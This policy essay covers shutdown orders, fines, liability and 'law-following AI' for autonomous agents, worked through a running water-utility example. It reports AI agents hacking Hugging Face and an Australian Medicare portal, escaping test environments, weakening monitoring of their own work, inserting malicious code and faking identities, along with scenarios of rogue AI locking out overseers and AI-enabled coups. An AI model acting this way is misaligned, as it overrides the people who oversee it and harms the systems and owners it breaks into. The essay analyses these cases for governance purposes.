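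The switch may also fail when someone needs it. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, suggests that the bill was inspired by a scenario in which a rogue AI changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. The July breach makes it reasonable to plan for a model that gets into systems it was supposed to stay out of, although the article treats the scenario as science fiction. Like the water agency's gateway, the switch should run on separate equipment, with credentials that the model never holds. H.R. 9917 treats interference with a shutdown as an incident but does not require this separation.

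### Services that depend on the model

A shutdown also harms people who did nothing wrong. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the June order cut off every customer in the middle of their work, and that Legion told the court its survival was at risk. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argues that an order meant to stop cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them.

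The choice between suspending one account and shutting down a whole model matters more when agents run infrastructure. Suppose 1,000 water utilities run their pumps with agents built on one model, and an agent at one utility starts closing the wrong valves. If the developer suspends that utility's account, only that utility has to switch to manual control. Shutting down the model would force all 1,000 to switch at once, and some would probably do it badly, so the shutdown could cause more water cut-offs than the faulty agent.

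Supporters of the bill can reply that it already provides for this. Orders must be proportionate, and CISA has to consider a framework in which services move to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Such a fallback is technically possible, since Anthropic already sends a request to an older model, Opus 4.8, when Fable 5's safety filter blocks it. But an older model might handle valves differently, so a utility would have to test it beforehand. Manual operation would still be the safest fallback. The bill would be stronger if it required developers to offer a fallback to customers that run infrastructure. Those customers should also have a duty to practise working without the agent.

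### Officials who misuse the power

An official who can switch off a company's main product has great influence over it, even without using the power. By June 2026 the administration and Anthropic were already in open conflict. In March, during the dispute over Anthropic's contract terms, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and a senior Pentagon official had called its chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar". Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity behind the June order, though his argument does not depend on it. The administration said it had acted on its own assessment of the risk.

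Kessler's testimony shows how the influence works. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share new models with the government before release. Asked what would happen if the next company did not volunteer, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. If a company risks losing its product by staying out, the scheme is not very voluntary.

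This is a strong objection to a vague power, but it also counts against having no statute, because the government halted two models without one. A law could at least define the trigger, require written reasons and set deadlines. Rasser proposes an independent review agency with 72 hours to check an urgent claim. It could then issue a temporary order, which would need independent validation and a written determination within 30 days. If the government missed a deadline, the order would lapse. The remedies would also depend on the danger. A minor bypass of safeguards might call for a patch and monitoring, while only an acute threat would call for an emergency order. Anthropic has said that it supports a government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, but it had just lost 18 days of sales and so has an interest in the details.

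H.R. 9917 only partly meets this standard. It has a defined trigger, a right to judicial review and a report to Congress, all of which were missing in June. But its orders do not expire, and the secretary can reject a petition by ignoring it for five days. Government delay therefore leaves an order in force, whereas under Rasser's proposal it would end the order. Congress could fix this by making orders expire after, say, 14 days unless the department persuades a court to extend them.

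### Copies beyond the developer's reach

All of these powers depend on the developer controlling every running copy of the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models. A developer that receives a shutdown order can turn off its own servers, but thousands of other copies will keep running. The same is true of a model whose weights someone has stolen. H.R. 9917 directs CISA to consider how companies make weights available when it updates its definitions. That might bring more of these developers under the bill, but it would not give them a way to recall weights that others have already downloaded.

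Shutdown powers could also push people towards such models. Rasser warns that each unpredictable interruption makes customers more likely to choose Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good. A utility that fears a shutdown order from Washington has a reason to run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no developer can turn it off. This has some benefit, since Hugging Face used its own open-source models to contain and investigate the July breach, and nobody could have taken them away partway through. But a strict law could reduce the share of agents that anyone other than their operator can shut down.

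One reply is to control the chips instead of the models. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, as Axios describes. The authorities could then stop a stolen or banned model by withholding the licence for the chip it ran on. This could work for new chips, but not for the many already in data centres or for chips from manufacturers in countries that reject the scheme. It would also let whoever issued the licences shut down any model on those chips, including harmless ones, so it would need much stronger safeguards against misuse than those in H.R. 9917.

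## Penalties, proof and agents that obey the law themselves

Shutting an agent down limits the harm once someone has noticed it, but most laws depend on people choosing to obey before anyone has to stop them. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson, who had promised the Senate that he would protect Cox's independence, resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, next in line, carried out the order, but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks.

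### What keeps an official within the law

Richardson had a promise to keep and a reputation to protect. An official who ignores a legal gate may also fear prosecution or dismissal, and many officials have sworn an oath to uphold the constitution. They can refuse an order to ignore the gate, resign, and explain why to a judge or a journalist.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds everyday controls such as supervision, separation of duties and professional judgement. An employee who has access and formal permission to do something may still hold back because it seems wrong in the circumstances. Organisations can build some of these controls into software, for example by implementing separation of duties as an independent approval. But Shajari sees no straightforward equivalent for professional responsibility or concern about a career.

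At the water agency, the pressures would reach about this far:

| Pressure | Duty engineer | The agency and its managers | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | Fine or prison | Fine for the agency; managers usually only if they were personally at fault | None |
| Dismissal | Loss of job and perhaps licence | Managers can lose their jobs | The agency can replace it, but it has no career to protect |
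| Disgrace | Loss of colleagues' respect | Bad press, though residents can't change supplier | None |
| Oath or professional duty | Personal commitment | Only through individual staff | Only what the developer has trained into it |
| Refusal | Can refuse, resign and speak out | Managers can decline to use the agent | Only if its training leads it to refuse |

Penalties therefore have to work through the people who build and run the agent, and those people may fear penalties but still be unable to control it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had strong reason to prevent another escape after the break-in, but according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that another agent escaped its test environment on 20 September, after the company had tightened security.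 OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for two more hours.

### When a fine deters

Skipping a gate saves time and money. A fine deters a calculating operator only if the chance of detection, *p*, multiplied by the fine, *F*, exceeds the gain from skipping the gate, *g*:

*p* × *F* > *g*

Suppose each approval of a long cut-off costs the water agency $3,000, mostly for the engineer's time and the water that leaks away while the repair crew waits. Inspectors visit rarely and find 2% of unapproved cut-offs. If the fine is $50,000, an unapproved cut-off costs the agency an average of $1,000 in fines, so skipping the approval saves $2,000. To remove that saving, the legislature could raise the fine above $150,000 or make the agency send the valve controller's history to the regulator automatically. If automatic reporting raised detection to 90%, a fine of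 $3,400 would be enough.

Managers probably seldom decide to skip a gate this openly. They are more likely to delay buying the equipment that would enforce it. Suppose faults cause six unapproved cut-offs a year, and a gateway costing $60,000 a year would reduce them to one. The gateway pays for itself only if it saves the agency an average of at least $12,000 in fines for each of the five cut-offs it prevents. With a $50,000 fine, the average saving is $1,000 if 2% of unapproved cut-offs are detected and $45,000 if 90% are.

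A public agency can also pass a fine on to its customers, including the people whose water it cut off. Managers can't so easily pass on a penalty imposed on them personally. If an unapproved cut-off carries even a 2% chance of losing a job worth $200,000 in future pay, the manager takes on an expected loss of $4,000 to save the agency money. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". As the AI Kill Switch Act's figures showed, even a fine of $20 million a day might be less than a model earns.

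California is seeking much less per violation, $2,500 from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count more violations, such as one for each person misled by a false statement. The state also wants court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter far more than the penalties.

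The same case shows how low the chance of detection can be. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents, about a third of those it had found, and nobody knows how many it missed.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

One of those incidents took place in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute but failed. Around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

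The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted to know why the government's systems had not detected the breach.

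Laws against hacking are a kind of legal gate, because they forbid access to a system without permission. They did not stop the agent, and OpenAI has faced no criminal charge. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported calls for prosecution. But the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A HeadTopics story, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, states that the agent broke no current law. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether it had, and no court has considered the question.

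### Knowledge and intent

Under the invented rule, a regulator has to prove only a long cut-off and a missing approval. What anyone knew or wanted is irrelevant.

Many serious crimes also require knowledge or intent. One of Australia's federal computer offences applies to a person who intends to cause access to restricted data and knows that the access is unauthorised. In the Medicare case, the agent that got in is not a person, and OpenAI says nobody there intended the break-in, including the employees who set the agent's task. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes the general point that courts cannot straightforwardly apply concepts such as intent to AI systems.

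These offences can also reward ignorance. Suppose the water agency's manager reads last month's logs, finds three unapproved cut-offs and leaves the agent running. After a fourth, a prosecutor could argue that the manager was reckless, having knowingly taken an unjustified risk. A manager who never opened the logs would be harder to convict.

A prosecutor could look for something like intent in the agent itself. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that courts could assess a "functional equivalent" of mental states, even if AI agents have no real ones. For instance, an agent's written plan to get around a login page would be good evidence of what it was trying to do, but would not show that anyone at the company shared that aim.

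Civil law avoids much of the difficulty because it is easier to prove what a company should have expected than what it intended. California relies on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable to anyone who deploys an agent.

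OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This reply weakens any argument that OpenAI could not have foreseen the problem, though it may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

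### Liability without a guilty mind

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. One is for officials to explore a new offence of "failure to prevent". It would apply to a company responsible for developing an AI model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they did not know of the danger.

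Under such an offence, the evidence would concern the model's actions and the company's precautions, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that an employee wanted the break-in. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011. A company whose agent pays a bribe must prove that it had adequate procedures. The Australian recommendation doesn't settle who would have to prove what. If prosecutors had to prove that OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable, they would need detailed knowledge of how it runs its tests.

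The offence as described also covers only developers. It would not apply to a water agency that bought a well-made agent and connected it to the valves without a gateway. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027, so it has time to extend the offence to operators.

The invented rule uses strict liability, so the agency pays for each unapproved cut-off however careful it was. This gives managers a reason to read the logs, because ignorance is no defence. But it can be harsh, for example when the cause was a vendor's faulty update that nobody could have detected. Blycha and colleagues warn that operators who cannot manage or insure against strict liability may have to stop using agents. A sensible compromise is to impose moderate fines without proof of fault, and reserve prison and the largest fines for people who knew about the breaches or were reckless.

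### Records and reports

Even strict liability requires evidence, and the company under investigation holds most of it. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A statute can let courts count missing records against the operator. If the valve controller's history shows a six-hour closure and the water agency cannot produce an approval, the court could presume that there was none. The agency would have a strong reason to keep its logs complete.

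An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. Loris Degioanni of the security company Sysdig told Live Science that overseers should rely on records the agent can't modify (*Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*).

Logs are little use to a regulator who does not know there is anything to look for. The Australian review therefore recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a time limit, and explore protections for companies that come forward. Suppose the water agency finds an unapproved cut-off in its own logs, and there is a 10% chance that anyone else will discover it. If the fine is $50,000, staying silent costs the agency $5,000 on average, so reporting saves it money only if the fine for a reported breach is below $5,000. If the law added a $500,000 fine for concealment, silence would cost $55,000 on average, and the agency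 would do better to report the breach and pay the full $50,000.

A reporting deadline usually starts when the company learns of the incident. In the Medicare case, up to 54 days passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. To shorten that period, the law would have to require companies to search for incidents as well as report them. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to send its email, a delay that it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. A 15-day deadline could have cut that delay in half.

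Australian agencies already have a duty to report serious data breaches, but Services Australia's record shows that a duty doesn't guarantee prompt reporting. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that 117 of the agency's 165 notices to the privacy regulator over seven years came 50 or more days after it became aware of the breach. OpenAI was faster than the agency was in those 117 cases.

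### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Fines, logs and reports affect the people around the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues want to change the agent as well. They propose "law-following AI" agents, which are loyal to the people they work for only within the law and refuse illegal actions even when ordered to take them. They call an agent that is loyal but willing to break the law an "AI henchman".

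The law would require this design in high-stakes settings, especially government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. The agents would have to follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but would have no legal rights. Since nobody can usefully punish an agent, its legal duties would mainly serve to define what engineers should build and test.

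Earlier legal scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that language models can read statutes, search for relevant cases and consult a human lawyer about hard questions. Some developers, including OpenAI in its published specification, already require their models to comply with applicable laws.

An agent without such training might treat a fine as a cost like any other. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks the law. An agent instructed to minimise the water agency's costs could reason the same way, and recommend skipping approvals whenever the agency was unlikely to be caught. O'Keefe and colleagues want obeying the law to be one of an agent's basic motives, so that it obeys even when a violation is unlikely to be detected.

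Suppose the operations manager tells the water agent at 11 p.m. to cut off District 7 immediately and promises that the engineer will sign in the morning. The gateway should block the command. But if the command goes through an old maintenance tool that bypasses the gateway, only the agent's refusal can prevent the cut-off. The agent may also recognise dangers that a fixed trigger misses, such as a two-hour cut-off during a fire.

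If the agent alone would refuse 90% of unapproved cut-offs and the gateway alone would block 95%, only 0.5% get through both, assuming they fail independently. But an outdated network map could cause both to fail at once.

### The people a ruler needs

The case for such agents is strongest in government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to keep offices running, and either group can refuse. If AI systems do this work and obey whoever controls them, a leader needs fewer people to cooperate. The report also warns that someone could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to one person.

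O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a team of AI agents, called Cyber SEAL Team Six, that follows an order to hack a candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a legal duty to disobey that order, but an AI henchman would carry it out and would have no conscience to make it confess afterwards.

Suppose an unlawful plan needs 20 officials, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real officials influence each other, though, and Bork's compliance shows that one or two refusals may not stop an order. Twenty copies of one AI model, given the same order, are likely to respond in much the same way. The check disappears if the model is willing to carry out unlawful orders, but if it reliably follows the law, every copy refuses and the check is stronger than it was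 with human officials.

The main objection is that a ruler who wants obedient agents could buy a different model, or have engineers train the refusals out of an open-weight one. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, reply that it is essential to verify that agents will obey the law before giving them government power. This would restrain a ruler only if someone outside the ruler's control, such as an auditor who reports to the legislature, tested the agents and repeated the tests after each update.

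### Who interprets an unclear statute

Shooting a rival is clearly illegal, but many gates have less clear requirements. The water agency's engineer, for example, must confirm that each clinic has "another source of water". Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether 40 crates of bottled water count, and the agent may have only a few minutes to decide.

*Giordano*, the case of the wiretap approved by the attorney general's assistant, is a harder test. A law-following agent handling the papers in 1970 would have had to predict the Supreme Court's 1974 ruling. If it had deferred to the Justice Department, it would have sent the application to the judge. If it had followed its own reading of the law instead, a private company's software would have overruled the attorney general on a question no court had settled.

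Supporters can reply that human officials face the same problem, and that they obey clear laws and ask a lawyer about the rest. An agent could do the same and keep a record of the answer. In an online discussion of his first articles on the idea, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, O'Keefe also said he did not want AI to follow every law, which seemed "both hard and unnecessary". A short list of serious prohibitions would leave fewer doubtful cases.

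This is a good answer for most decisions, but it leaves a lot of power with whoever gives the legal advice. A president's own lawyers may approve something that a court would later forbid. Before an irreversible act, the agent should need a legal answer from someone outside the chain of command, preferably a judge.

Designers should also let an agent decline tasks it judges unlawful, but never let it resist a shutdown or take unilateral action. An agent that interprets the law might decide that an order to shut it down was unlawful, and it might have a respectable argument, since legal scholars doubted the basis of the order against Fable 5. The water agent, for example, may refuse to close a valve, but it should not lock the manager out of the controls.

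An agent that obeyed every law could still do harm, because legislators wrote most laws with human abilities in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a planning office can handle one resident's objection to a new reservoir, but an agent that filed 50,000 different objections overnight could paralyse the office without breaking any rule.

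### How well agents notice missing permission

To obey a gate, an agent has to notice that it lacks permission and then stop. Early refusal tests were simpler and measured whether a model would produce forbidden content. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's figures for GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. It refused between 85% and 99% of the requests it should have refused, depending on the test, but answered only 71% to 85% of the acceptable ones. Newer models are much more capable, but these figures show why a test has to count wrongful refusals too, since a water agent that refused 15% of lawful commands would also be dangerous.

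More recently, Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%, Live Science reports. In the most serious cases, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to win over its maintainer. Mistakes in some of the tests made the task difficult or impossible to complete as intended, and some agents looked for another way. The rate is therefore probably higher than in ordinary work, but a legal gate creates the same situation, because an agent without approval can't finish its task by permitted means.

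Days after the institute published its findings, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation. The same month, the company disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring of their own work.

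In these failures, the agents seem to have treated a barrier as another problem to solve to reach the goal. Ignorance of the law is unlikely to be the cause, because a model that can break into a government server could almost certainly explain that doing so without permission is illegal. A high score on a law exam is therefore weak evidence that an agent will obey a gate.

O'Keefe and colleagues can reply that they never expected agents to follow the law by default. Nobody had legally required these agents to do so, and OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards from the one that entered the Medicare portal. The failures support the case for requiring it, but they show how far some agents were from complying. The cancelled release is more encouraging because it shows that a developer can test for this behaviour and hold a model back.

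A regulator could make such tests compulsory for agents that exercise government power. Evaluators would give the agent tasks that it can complete only by acting without a required approval, and count how often it stops and asks. They would mix in tasks with a valid approval to catch agents that refuse everything. If an agent stopped in all 300 unapproved cases, the evaluators could be about 95% confident that it would go ahead without permission less than 1% of the time in similar cases, as long as it behaved the same way outside the tests. That might be good enough for the water agency, which also has a gateway. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 cases without a failure.
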